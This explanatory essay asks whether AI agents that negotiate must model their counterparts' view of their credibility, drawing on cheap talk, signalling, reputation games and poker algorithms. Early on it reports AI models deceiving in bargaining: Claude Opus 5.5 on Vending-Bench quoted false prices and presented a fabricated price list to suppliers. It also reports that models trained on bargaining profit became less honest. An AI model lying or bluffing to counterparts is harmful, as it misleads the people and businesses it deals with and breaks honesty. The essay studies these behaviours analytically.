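# Whether AI agents that negotiate and persuade must model their own perceived credibility

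## What would it mean for an agent to model its own credibility?

AI agents, which now mostly run on large language models (the kind of program behind chatbots), bargain over prices, settle terms with suppliers and try to change people's minds. How well such an agent does depends partly on what its counterpart, the person or program on the other side, thinks of it. A buyer who thinks a seller is honest will act on a claim that the same buyer would dismiss from a known liar. An agent's perceived credibility is its counterpart's estimate of its honesty, competence and intentions. The claim that an agent must represent this estimate internally goes further than the claim that the estimate affects the outcome. A flower's success, for example, depends on what attracts bees, even though the flower has no representation of their preferences.

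Suppose an agent selling a used van falsely tells the buyer that it has another offer. The lie works only if the buyer gives the claim some weight, concludes that the agent will refuse a low bid, and raises hers. To produce this effect, the agent may need to represent only that bids tend to rise after such claims. Or it may need to represent much more, including that this particular buyer has begun to doubt the agent, why she has, and what would restore her trust.

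Agents already make such claims. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a report on language models running a simulated vending-machine business, describes one made by an AI buyer. Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, had paid its supplier $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discount it had requested but not received. The new supplier matched the false price. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its former distributor's price list. In the one line of reasoning that Andon Labs printed from that run, the model works out the figures but does not mention whether the supplier would believe them. One line cannot show that the model had no view on this, but it could have acted the same way without one.

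*Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study of bargaining between language models, shows the counterpart's side of such an exchange. In one negotiation, the seller's cost was 22.4, and the buyer, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, made three offers, all above that cost. The seller misstated its cost, and the buyer later used the false figure in a written explanation that the seller never saw. So the buyer did form something like a belief based on the claim. It remains unclear what, if anything, the seller represented about the buyer's opinion of it.

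### Cheap talk, bluffs and beliefs about beliefs

Economists call the van seller's sentence cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". The buyer cannot check the sentence when she receives it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) points out that such talk has no direct effect on anyone's payoff but a large indirect one, because people respond to it. In the paper's example, Sally knows her own ability, and a firm must give her either a demanding job or an easy one. If she is happier in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to misstate it, and the firm can take her word. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, she would claim high ability either way, so her claim gives the firm no information.

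The usual way out of that second predicament is a costly signal, an act that conveys information because it would not be worthwhile for a different kind of agent. An able Sally might get more schooling than a less able one would choose to match. The van seller might let the buyer's bid lapse overnight, which would be foolish if no other buyer were waiting.

A bluff is a message or move meant to make the counterpart think the agent's position is stronger than it is. Many bluffs are plain lies. *PieArena* (2026), a test of language models in negotiation, instructs its lie-detecting judge to count false claims about one's own best alternative to a deal, and also invented people or approvals used as leverage. The phantom offer for the van would count as both. Other bluffs are harder to classify. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who would pay twenty, and whose seller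 knows it, but who declares himself firmly resolved not to go above sixteen. If the seller gives way, it is not clear that the buyer fooled him. Schelling also describes a buyer who makes his statement credible without improving the seller's opinion of him. This buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. It is then true that he will not pay more, and he only has to show the seller the bet.

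The phrase "meant to" in the definition of a bluff should not be taken too literally. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) score language models for honesty in haggling over rice and soap, and treat words like "lying" and "believing" as metaphors when applied to models. The same caution applies to "bluff". An agent acts on a policy, a learned or written rule that maps what it has observed to what it does, and a policy can produce bluffs without containing any plan to deceive.

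A credibility model adds a second-order belief, a belief about what someone else believes. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the pattern as A thinking that B believes something. The van seller, for example, would believe that the buyer thinks the claim is made up. Forming and acting on such beliefs is part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others and to use those attributions. Human bargainers do this constantly. Farrell and Rabin describe a listener who starts from the ordinary meaning of a claim and then asks why the speaker would want her to believe it. A speaker who anticipates that question can prepare for it, and Schelling treats this mutual awareness of being interpreted as the normal condition of bargaining.

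### What the buyer is estimating

The division of credibility into parts is at least as old as Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, which lists three things in a speaker's character that make an audience believe him apart from any proof: good sense, good moral character and goodwill. Aristotle derives them from the ways advice goes wrong. A speaker who lacks good sense forms a false opinion, one who lacks good character forms a true opinion but says something else, and a sensible, upright speaker who does not care about his hearers may fail to recommend what he knows to be best. Throughout, Aristotle describes how the speaker appears to the audience. The speaker who inspires trust is the one "thought to have" all three qualities, and persuasion by character works, he says, when the speech itself makes the audience think the speaker credible.

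Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, drew nearly the same list from research in management and psychology, and they note the parallel in a footnote. Their terms are ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability means skill within a specific domain. Integrity means that the trusting party sees the other as holding to principles she finds acceptable, which includes honesty but is broader. Benevolence is how far she believes the other wants to do her good, profit motive aside. "Intentions" is the better word for a bargaining agent, because a buyer doesn't expect much benevolence from an agent selling a van but does want to know whether the agent is after a quick sale or trying to get rid of a van with a bad engine.

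Mayer and colleagues hold that each part can vary independently. If so, a credibility model would have to track each one separately. The buyer who says "I'm not sure about that" may suspect the seller of lying. She may think the seller is honest but has been fooled by a time-waster who will never pay. Or she may accept that the other offer is real and worry about why the seller is so keen to be rid of the van. Proof of the offer would address the suspicion of lying but not a worry about the engine. A single running score of "how much she trusts me" would show the seller that something was wrong, but not which reply to choose.

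In their model, a buyer's opinion of the seller only partly explains her behavior, for two further reasons. First, people differ in their general propensity to trust. A wary buyer may be wary of everyone, and an agent that took her wariness as a judgment of itself would misjudge its own credibility. Second, people cooperate without trust when something else protects them. A buyer with an independent inspection and a money-back contract can buy from a seller she thinks is a crook.

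### How much the seller could represent

In the least demanding case, the seller only responds to signs of trust or doubt. When the buyer writes that she finds the other offer hard to believe, the seller drops the subject and lowers the price slightly, because in training that response to similar sentences tended to lead to a sale. No state inside the agent represents her opinion. The behaviour can still be subtle, since the policy can take in the whole conversation and, with enough training, may respond differently to many degrees of doubt.

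An agent with a credibility model also has a representation of how credible it seems, which it updates during the encounter, consults when choosing what to do, and discards when the sale is over. This should affect its behavior even before the buyer expresses any doubt. Suppose the seller mentioned an hour ago that its advertisement had drawn no replies. A seller that tracks how it looks can work out that the phantom offer will now sound invented, and not mention it. It can also use the same estimate in several decisions. If it thinks the buyer already suspects it of lying, it should expect her to doubt a deadline and a promise about the gearbox as well, and should bring documents for both. A merely responsive seller would have to learn each of these adjustments separately.

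A lasting self-image is a credibility model that the agent keeps from one encounter to the next. Suppose a dealer caught the seller bluffing last week. A seller with a lasting self-image expects other dealers to doubt its claims about competing offers, so it opens the next negotiation with evidence. A seller that discards its credibility model after each sale doesn't anticipate that doubt and may make the same mistake again.

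Two neighbouring things are easy to confuse with a lasting self-image. Reputation is what others believe about an agent because of its record, wherever that record sits; a page of bad reviews can ruin the seller's week without the seller holding any trace of it. And an agent may keep a lasting record of other people. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language models negotiate in repeated games, and each one keeps a list of trust scores, one per counterpart, which it revises after every game and takes into the next. The list records how far the agent trusts them. A lasting self-image would record how far they trust the agent. (Whether either kind of credibility model deserves the name of a self-model is a separate matter.)

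### Modelling before the sale and during it

A designer may have thought about credibility before the seller met its first buyer. A designer who writes the instruction "mention other offers once, early, and never after admitting that the advertisement drew no replies" has thought hard about how buyers see sellers, but the finished agent only follows the rule. Training can produce the same rule without anyone thinking about buyers, much as natural selection shaped the flower.

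Miceli-Barone and colleagues further trained language models with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, using bargaining profit as the reward. The models became better at bargaining and less honest. Because the reward was based only on profit, a counterpart's opinion of the agent could affect the training only by affecting the deals. The result doesn't show whether the trained models estimate how the other side sees them when they negotiate, or have just learned tactics that increase profit.

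So a system can be well adapted to its perceived credibility even if the agent in it doesn't represent that credibility. An agent that learned its behaviour may still have a credibility model, because training can produce an agent that estimates its perceived credibility at run time.

### What "must" could mean, and what would settle it

On a strict reading, "must" means that no agent can succeed at bargaining or persuasion without modelling its perceived credibility. This is hard to believe, since an auto-reply that sent "I have another offer" to everyone enquiring about a van would sell some vans at a better price. One success by a system that is fully understood and plainly contains no such model is enough to refute the strict reading. Supporting it would require something close to a proof that every successful policy contains a state representing the counterpart's opinion of the agent's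 credibility. Examples of agents that lacked such a state and failed would not be enough, however many there were.

On a more plausible reading, an agent needs a credibility model to get the best or most reliable results in some class of situations, such as long negotiations with suspicious counterparts. To test this, researchers could compare otherwise identical agents, giving one an estimate of how its counterpart sees it, removing that estimate, or supplying a false one, and see whether results change. They would need to control for general reasoning, since an agent told to reflect on its image also reasons more overall, and that alone may help. Equally good results without the model across the whole class would count against this reading, as would a demonstration that the best policy for those situations never needs to take the counterpart's opinion into account.

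A weaker claim is that capable learners tend to acquire a credibility model, whether or not they need one, because it helps them predict what happens next. This could be true even if the model made little difference to results, and it could be false even if a model would help, because training might keep finding simpler strategies. To test the claim, researchers would have to look inside agents trained only to succeed, find internal states that track the counterpart's opinion of the agent better than the visible wording and prices do, and show that altering those states changes the agent's moves. Repeatedly finding such states in strong agents built in different ways would support the claim, while finding strong agents without them would weaken it.

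For both of these weaker readings, the most readily available evidence is the agent's observed tactics, which are also the least conclusive evidence because they do not reveal what produced them. Schelling remarked that an observer can seldom tell whether a human negotiator is using a tactic through conscious logic, by intuition or inadvertently, and this applies even more to a neural network. An agent's written reasoning is some help, but it can contradict what the agent does. *Who Should Know What?* reports 11 cases in which a model's explanation recommended rejecting an offer that the model then accepted.

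Asking the seller what the buyer thinks of it is not enough either. In *Position*, a paper on how researchers test theory of mind in language models, Riemer and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting sensibly to them. In their tests, prominent open models did well at the literal kind but not at the functional kind. *DialToM* (2026), a later test built around the same distinction, also warns that a model's accurate predictions about another agent may have no bearing on what the model then does. A seller could therefore correctly answer that the buyer thinks it is a liar, then mention the other offer again. Riemer and colleagues also point out that a system can in principle predict another agent perfectly without forming any explicit description of that agent's mental state. So even a seller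 that always foresaw the buyer's doubts and acted well on them might lack a credibility model. To find out, an experimenter would have to intervene on the seller's internal states or confront it with a kind of doubt that was absent from its training.

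## When does the counterpart's opinion change what the agent should do?

A few assumptions turn the van seller's phantom offer into a problem with an exact answer. Suppose sellers like this one have a genuine rival offer 30% of the time, buyers know this, and there are two kinds of seller. An honest seller mentions a rival offer only when it has one, while an opportunist always mentions one. The buyer can't tell which kind she is dealing with, but she assigns a probability p to the seller being honest. Here p represents the seller's perceived credibility, considering only honesty.

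When a rival offer exists, either kind of seller mentions it. When none exists, only an opportunist does, so the buyer hears a false claim with probability 0.7(1 − p). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her belief that the offer is real once she has heard the claim:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7(1 − p))

The buyer's belief that the offer is real is 0.81 if p is 0.9, but only 0.46 if p is 0.5. If she raises her bid only when the offer seems more likely real than not, she will respond to the claim when p is above 4/7, or about 0.57, and ignore it otherwise. For this decision, the seller needs to know only whether p is above that threshold, and should make the same move whether p is 0.6 or 0.95.

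Claiming a rival offer also changes p, the buyer's probability that the seller is honest. In a group of 90 honest sellers and 10 opportunists, say 27 of the honest sellers have a rival offer and mention it, and all 10 opportunists claim to have one. Then 27 of the 37 claims come from honest sellers, so hearing the claim lowers p from 0.9 to 0.73.

| Her opinion before the claim (p) | Her belief that the offer is real | Her opinion after the claim |
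|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

This happens even when the claim is true, because the buyer cannot check it and opportunists make such claims more often. If the same seller later sells her a second van and again mentions a rival offer, her belief in the offer is 0.61 and her opinion of the seller drops to 0.45. After a third claim, her belief is 0.44 and she ignores the claim, so a seller that starts at 0.9 can use the tactic twice.

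The buyer may also discover a lie later. Suppose a successful bluff earns the seller $500 now, the buyer discovers it with probability q, and discovery costs the seller $800 on the next sale. If the seller values a dollar from the next sale as much as 90 cents today, the expected cost of bluffing is q × 0.9 × 800, or 720q. The bluff pays only if q is below 500/720, about 0.69.

The buyer's opinion affects all three quantities. The seller gets the $500 only if p is high enough for her to believe the claim. The $800 is roughly the value of having her trust next time, so a seller she already distrusts has little to lose. A suspicious buyer is also more likely to call the supposed rival, which raises q. But a seller that had learned the three figures from experience could decide correctly without working out p.

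### When the buyer knows the seller's motive

In that example, the buyer was unsure what kind of seller she faced. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies cheap talk from a better-informed sender to a receiver whose action determines how well both do. Suppose the van's condition lies between 0 (scrap) and 1 (perfect), and the buyer considers every value equally likely. She wants her bid to match the condition, and she knows the seller wants it to be 0.1 higher. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the difference between the actual bid and the bid they want.

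Exact reports cannot work. If the buyer believed them, a seller with a van at 0.5 would report 0.6. She would learn to subtract 0.1, the seller would add more, and the figures would soon mean nothing. A coarser vocabulary works better, with the seller saying "poor" for any van below 0.3 and "good" for the rest. The buyer then bids the average of the range she hears, which is 0.15 for "poor" and 0.65 for "good". A seller whose van is exactly at 0.3 would like a bid of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both bids, so it does not care which word it uses. Sellers with worse vans prefer "poor", and sellers with better ones prefer "good". This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could gain by changing only its own strategy.

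In this example, the seller can convey at most two grades when the bias is 0.1, seven when it is 0.01, and none when it is 0.25 or more. With no grades to convey, the only equilibrium left is a babbling one, in which the seller's words carry no information about the van and the buyer ignores them. Babbling is always possible, even when the two sides want nearly the same thing. Crawford and Sobel proved that, in general, the sender in equilibrium divides the range of what it might know into parts and in effect reports only which part the truth lies in.

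So the buyer's view of the seller's intentions determines how much the seller can usefully say. But that view is fixed in this problem, because she knows the seller's bias from the start and nothing the seller says will change her mind about it. A seller could play perfectly by following the rule "say 'poor' below 0.3 and 'good' otherwise", which doesn't mention the buyer, although finding that rule took reasoning about her.

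### Signals that work on a distrustful buyer

In Michael Spence's model of education, one of the earliest studies of signalling, workers signal their ability through schooling rather than words. Sobel's survey *Signaling Games* (2007) explains that schooling can reveal ability to an employer only if, whenever a less able worker would accept extra schooling in exchange for higher pay, an abler worker would strictly prefer to make that exchange. Economists call this the single-crossing condition.

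A warranty can also show that a van is sound. If the buyer will pay $3,000 more for a van she thinks is sound, and each month of warranty costs the seller $50 in expected repairs on a sound van and $400 on a bad one, then a warranty of seven and a half months would cost the seller of a bad van the whole $3,000. The seller of a sound van can offer that warranty at an expected cost of $375, so the buyer can tell the two vans apart. Sobel constructs this kind of equilibrium from the lowest type up. The lowest type sends the signal it would choose anyway, and each higher type sends the cheapest signal that the type just below has no reason to copy. Every type but the lowest ends up worse off than if the receiver could see the truth, because it has to pay for the signal.

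The buyer's opinion of the seller's honesty doesn't affect this calculation. The right length is seven and a half months whether that opinion starts at 0.9 or 0.1.

Her opinion does affect whether the warranty is worth offering. Suppose that warranties are unusual in this market, that she draws no conclusion from their absence, and that she already thinks the van is 95% likely to be sound. She will then pay within $150 of the full premium without one, so a seller that spends $375 to convince her loses money. The effect also depends on how she interprets a warranty. There is an equilibrium in which nobody offers one because buyers would take it as a sign of a bad van. Theorists often rule out such beliefs with the intuitive criterion, which forbids the receiver to attribute a signal to a type that could never gain by sending it. The seller of a bad van could never gain from an eight-month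 warranty. But a real buyer may not follow the criterion, so an agent that offered her a warranty would need some idea of how she would interpret it.

Documents can also make trust unnecessary. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which senders may withhold information but cannot lie, and studies the cases in between, where senders can lie but incur a penalty for it. If the van seller has the rival's signed offer and the buyer can verify it, she will be certain the offer exists, whatever she thinks of the seller. So when evidence is easy to get, an agent might do better to collect it than to estimate how far its counterpart trusts its word.

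### Telling the truth in order to lie later

Spence's worker sends a signal once, and nothing she did earlier affects how the employer reads it. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considers an agent whose motives are uncertain and who can show that it is reliable only through its actions over time. The agent becomes credible by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information, and at some point it may gain by using that credibility to deceive. Even a hostile sender may therefore have a reason to tell the truth for a while.

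An example with two deals shows this. Suppose that the opportunist can now choose when to lie, and that the buyer learns after each deal whether the seller's claim was true. She starts with p at 0.7. Her believing a claim is worth $500 to the opportunist in the first deal and $2,000 in the second, or $1,800 today after a 10% discount. The opportunist has no rival offer in the first deal. Lying would gain it $500 but lose it the $1,800, because she would never believe it again, so it keeps quiet. In the second deal it has no future deal to protect, so it claims a rival offer. Her belief in the offer rises to 0.59, as in the table, and she raises her bid. If the larger deal had come first, the opportunist would have lied immediately.

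Good conduct is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a dishonest seller would have behaved differently. Honest and dishonest sellers behaved identically in the first deal, so the buyer was right to keep her opinion at 0.7.

This makes things harder for an opportunist whose credibility starts at 0.5. If it always waits until the second deal to lie, the buyer will still put the probability that it is honest at 0.5, and the lie will fail. That probability can rise only if some opportunists reveal themselves in the first deal. If they lie in that deal one time in four when they have no offer, a seller that held back is honest with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 4/7, exactly the level at which the buyer becomes willing to raise her bid.

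Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that in models of this sort, an agent usually builds trust first, then destroys it by exploiting it. In their own model, however, the agent benefits most when the target has a low opinion of the competence part of its credibility. The agent is a spy with no appearance of friendship to maintain, because the target already knows it is an adversary, but the target doesn't know whether it has secret intelligence. If the spy waits a while before using its intelligence, it appears ignorant, and the target begins to act more openly.

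### An opinion over many encounters

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, tracked an opinion through a long series of encounters. In their model, firms decide one after another whether to enter a monopolist's market. If a firm stays out, it gets 0 and the monopolist earns a, which is greater than 1. If the firm enters and the monopolist gives way, the firm gets b, which is between 0 and 1, and the monopolist gets 0. If the monopolist fights, it loses 1 and the firm gets b − 1, which is a loss.

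The economist Reinhard Selten showed that when everyone knows the payoffs, the monopolist cannot deter later entrants by fighting the early ones, though this seems the obvious strategy. Fighting the last firm would deter nobody, so the monopolist will give way, and the last firm, foreseeing this, enters. Fighting the second-to-last firm would therefore change nothing, so that firm enters too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, back to the first.

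In Kreps and Wilson's version, the firms think there is a small chance that the monopolist is "strong", meaning that it would rather fight than give way. Each firm can see every earlier move. A strong monopolist always fights, so giving way even once proves that the monopolist is weak, and every later firm enters.

In their worked example, b is 1/2 and the firms initially put the chance that the monopolist is strong at 0.1. When n firms are left, including the one whose turn it is, that firm stays out if it puts this chance above (1/2)ⁿ. With four left, the threshold is 1/16, so the firm stays out, as did all the firms before it. With three left, the threshold is 1/8, so the firm enters. A weak monopolist then fights with probability 1/3. The total probability of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9/3 = 0.4, so a firm that sees one raises its estimate to 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. That equals the threshold with two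 firms left, so the next firm is indifferent between entering and staying out. If it enters and the monopolist fights again, the estimate rises to 1/2. A weak monopolist gives way to the last firm if it enters.

Even a tiny initial doubt can deter entry. With b at 1/2 and a suspicion of one in a thousand, firms stay out as long as more than ten remain, because even a weak monopolist would certainly fight to protect its reputation. The monopolist's patience matters more than the size of the doubt. A weak monopolist gives way at the first entry if it values a unit of profit in the next round at less than 1/(a + 1) today, much as the van seller should ignore a cost that falls far enough in the future. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, likewise found that costly aggression against early entrants can be rational because it builds a reputation that deters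 others.

An agent sometimes needs to model more than what others believe about it. It may also need to model what they think it knows about their beliefs. Kreps and Wilson describe a case, which they credit to Milgrom, in which every firm knows that the monopolist is weak but none is sure that the others know. Even a monopolist that knows this may fight early on, to help convince later firms that it is unsure whether they know. An agent that considered only the firms' belief that it is weak would wrongly give way in this case.

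Kreps and Wilson also let the monopolist be unsure about a single rival that can enter again and again. The monopolist's best move then depends on both the rival's estimate of the probability that the monopolist is strong and the monopolist's estimate of the probability that the rival is strong. Each side, if weak, usually holds out for another round, with a small chance of giving in each time.

### When the sender can tie its own hands

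In all of these models, the counterpart has to ask why the agent is saying or doing something. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, removed this question by assuming that the sender chooses a test in public and must report the result truthfully. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction regardless of guilt. The judge thinks the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and convicts if the evidence raises this to at least 0.5. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The best investigation for the prosecutor returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. "Guilty" then comes up in 60% of cases and is correct in half of them, which is just enough for the judge to convict each time, even though she knows the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

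The judge can tolerate false results for at most 3/7, or 43%, of innocent defendants. This matches the van example, where the buyer can tolerate at most a 43% chance that the seller is an opportunist, since opportunists make all the false claims. But the buyer's figure is an opinion of the seller, while the judge's is a published property of the test. As Kamenica and Gentzkow put it, the "Sender needn't worry about Receiver's interpretation of his actions". The judge's opinion of the prosecutor's honesty makes no difference, but the prosecutor still has to know what she believes about the defendant and how sure she must be before she convicts.

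Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that real institutions sometimes come close to this power to commit. American law requires prosecutors to hand over evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals accept only trials that researchers registered before enrolling patients. An AI seller might come close too, if its operator could prove to buyers which rule it was following. With commitment, the sender gains at least as much as in any other communication game with the same preferences and prior beliefs.

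Habu's thesis on trust in communication uses this contrast to define trust. If the audience can trust the sender to follow its announced strategy, the result is Bayesian persuasion, and if it cannot, the result is cheap talk. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* allows for degrees of trust. With probability x the published rule determines the report, and otherwise the sender says whatever it likes. In the van example, the best rule for a seller with full credibility (x = 1) falsely reports an offer in 3/7 of the cases where there is none. If x is 0.8, the rule can allow false reports in only 2/7 of those cases, to make up for the times when the seller ignores it. At 4/7 it can allow none. The buyer still raises her bid 60% of the time at each of these levels, but just below 4/7 no rule can persuade her to raise it at all. An accurate estimate of its own credibility therefore matters most to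 a seller close to 4/7.

### From the problem to the agent

In each of these models, the economist writes down the counterpart's opinion, or the motive the counterpart attributes to the agent, and derives the agent's best policy from it. Kreps and Wilson's equations show why this doesn't imply that an agent must represent that opinion internally to play well.

In the main equilibrium, the firms' estimate of the probability that the monopolist is strong is a sufficient statistic, meaning that at any stage it is all a player needs to know about the past. But the estimate is itself a function of the public history. If the monopolist has ever given way, the estimate is zero. Otherwise, it depends only on the firms' initial suspicion and when the monopolist last fought. A weak monopolist can therefore match the equilibrium at every point with a policy that refers only to its own past moves. Once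 it has given way, it always gives way. Until then, it fights for certain while many firms remain, and near the end it fights with a probability listed for the current stage and the date of its last fight.

The same substitution works in general, because an agent can estimate its counterpart's opinion only from what it has observed. If the best move depends on that estimate, then some rule leads directly from the observations to the best move. An agent can follow that rule without forming the estimate, as a poker program might when deciding whether to bluff. The need to act optimally therefore doesn't, by itself, imply that the agent must represent the opinion.

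This conclusion also holds for real counterparts, although the rule is harder to find. In reviewing formal models of persuasion, Little (2023) considers only receivers who understand the speaker's strategy and update by Bayes' rule. A monopolist facing such firms can calculate what they think from the record, but a van seller facing an ordinary buyer has to judge what she thinks from her questions, her tone and how quickly she replies. A policy can respond directly to these observations as well.

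A better argument for a credibility model is that it condenses the history an agent has to track. If ten firms have each had their turn, and each either stayed out, entered and met a fight, or entered unopposed, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible histories. A conversation about a van has vastly more, too many for an agent to store a separate move for each. The agent needs a summary, and the counterpart's opinion is often a good one, but it isn't always the only one or even an adequate one. In Kreps and Wilson's main case, the monopolist could instead track whether it has ever given way and when it last fought, which is just as short a summary. They also note that when a is less than 1, there is no equilibrium in which a firm's choice depends only on its estimate of the monopolist, because the choice also depends on what happened in the last few rounds.

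The difference between an agent's record and its counterpart's opinion matters when the opinion changes but the record stays the same. Suppose six firms remain, no firm has entered so far, and the next one now does. If the firms initially thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the monopolist was strong, a weak monopolist should always fight. If they initially thought the chance was one in a hundred, a weak monopolist should fight only about 31% of the time. The monopolist has behaved identically in both markets, and a policy fitted to the first would fight every time in the second. An agent that estimated the firms' opinion could correct for this, since entry with six firms left suggests they think the monopolist is probably weak. But a policy trained in both markets could make the same correction without the estimate, by learning to fight less often after such an early entry.

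## Can an agent bluff well without representing what its opponent believes?

Poker is a good place to test that conclusion because players bluff constantly and the best bluffing rate can be calculated exactly. Suppose all the cards are out and the pot holds $100. The agent is equally likely to have a hand that is certain to win or one that is certain to lose. Its opponent knows these odds but can't see the hand. The agent can bet $100 or check, which means betting nothing and comparing hands for the pot. If it bets, she can fold and give up the pot, or call, which means matching the bet and seeing the agent's hand.

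When she calls a bluff, she wins the pot and the agent's bet. When she calls a good hand, she loses the amount of her call. If the pot is P, the bet is b and a share x of the agent's bets are bluffs, her average gain from calling is

x(P + b) − (1 − x)b

Folding gains her nothing, so she is indifferent when this equals zero, which happens at x = b/(P + 2b). That is a quarter for a bet of half the pot, a third for a pot-sized bet, and two fifths for a bet of twice the pot. Larger bets support more bluffs because she risks more by calling, relative to what she can win.

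To make a third of its pot-sized bets bluffs, the agent should bet with every winning hand and with half of its losing ones. In 100 hands, it then makes 50 bets with good hands and 25 bluffs. Its average winnings per hand, including the pot, depend on her response as follows:

| Agent's policy | If she always folds | If she always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluff | $50 | $100 |
| Bluff with half the losing hands | $75 | $75 |
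| Bluff with every losing hand | $100 | $50 |

If the agent never bluffs, an opponent who knows this will always fold to its bets, and the agent earns $50. It also earns $50 if it always bluffs, because an opponent who knows this will always call. Bluffing with half the losing hands earns $75 whatever she does. To play this way, the agent needs a table with two entries: with a winning hand, bet; with a losing hand, flip a coin and bet on heads. The table doesn't include the opponent's belief that one bet in three is a bluff, though that belief follows from it.

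### How a program finds the table

Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, explain how a program can work out such a table for itself. Their example is Kuhn poker, in which two players each put one chip in the pot and take one card from a deck of three, numbered 1 to 3. They then take turns to pass or bet one chip. Passing after a bet means folding, and otherwise the higher card wins. The pot is 2 and the bet is 1, so by the formula a quarter of bets should be bluffs. This is one of the first player's best strategies:

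| Own card | First move | Reply if the opponent bets after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Bet | Not needed |
| 2 | Pass | Call two times in three |
| 1 | Bet one time in three | Fold |

The program learns from regret, which is how much more another action would have earned than the one chosen. Neller and Lanctot start with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. A player who chooses rock against paper loses a dollar. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won a dollar, so the regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next game, the player chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If the player then chooses scissors against rock, that adds a regret of 1 for rock and 2 for paper. The totals for rock, paper and scissors are now 1, 3 and 2, so the probabilities become 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

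In 2007, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, adapted this idea to games with hidden cards and several moves. Their method, counterfactual regret minimization, treats each combination of a player's own cards and the betting so far as a separate decision point. Kuhn poker has 12 of them. The program plays both sides and goes through the following steps:

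1. At every decision point, give each action the same probability.
2. Calculate what each action would earn against the other side's current strategy, and subtract what the current mixture of actions earns. The result is the regret for that action.
3. Multiply the regret by the probability that the deal and the other side's moves would lead to this point, and add it to a running total.
4. Set new probabilities in proportion to the positive totals.
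5. Repeat from step 2 many times, then average the strategies from all the rounds.

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy approaches an equilibrium, but the strategy from the last round may not.

The opponent's belief plays a part in this training. When the program updates the decision point "holds the 2 and faces a bet", it weights the case where the bettor holds the 3 by how often the bettor bets a 3, and the case where the bettor holds the 1 by how often it bets a 1. As the strategies settle, these weights approach a ratio of three to one, which is the opponent's belief that one bet in four is a bluff. But the finished table keeps only the action probabilities. At run time, the program looks up its own card and the betting so far, draws a random number and acts.

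The method also works on games people play for money. Zinkevich and colleagues applied it to two-player limit hold'em, a poker game with fixed bet sizes. They grouped similar hands together, which left about 57 million decision points, and ran two billion rounds. Within this simplified game, even a perfect opponent could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand from the resulting strategy, while a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths. In 2015, researchers essentially solved the full game with a later version of the method, after running 4,800 processors for 68 days. A program can therefore bluff almost perfectly in a serious game without estimating what its opponent believes, so the strict reading of "must" is false for bluffing.

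### Programs that search during the hand

Players in no-limit hold'em choose how much to bet, which creates too many positions for a computer to store a complete strategy in a table. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) puts the number in the two-player game above 10¹⁶⁴. The best-known poker programs of 2017 to 2020 therefore calculated part of their strategy during the hand. DeepStack and Libratus played the two-player game in 2017, and Libratus beat top professionals by about 15 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). Pluribus beat elite players in games with several players in 2019, and ReBeL, from Facebook's AI laboratory, followed in 2020.

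A chess program can search ahead from the position on the board. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, which introduced ReBeL, that this fails in poker because the value of an action can depend on how likely the player was to choose it.

In the $100 pot, suppose the agent has a losing hand and its search assumes that the opponent calls half the time, as she should. A bluff then wins $100 half the time and loses $100 half the time, so it averages zero, the same as checking. This tie gives the agent no reason to bluff with half its losing hands rather than all of them. An agent that always bluffed in such ties would earn $50 a hand instead of $75 once the opponent adjusted. To find the right rate, the search has to include the hands that the agent doesn't hold, because what the opponent concludes from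 a bet depends on how the agent would have played those hands too.

ReBeL handles this with a public belief state, which combines what all the players can see with the probability that each player holds each possible hand. The probabilities are those an onlooker would assign if they knew everyone's policy but saw no private cards. In Kuhn poker, the onlooker first gives each of the first player's possible cards a probability of 1/3. If that player follows the table above and bets, the probabilities become 3/4 for the 3, zero for the 2 and 1/4 for the 1. If it passes, they become zero for the 3, 3/5 for the 2 and 2/5 for the 1. An agent that has bet with the 1 can see its card, but its search still uses the 3/4 probability that it holds the 3, because the opponent's best reply depends on that probability.

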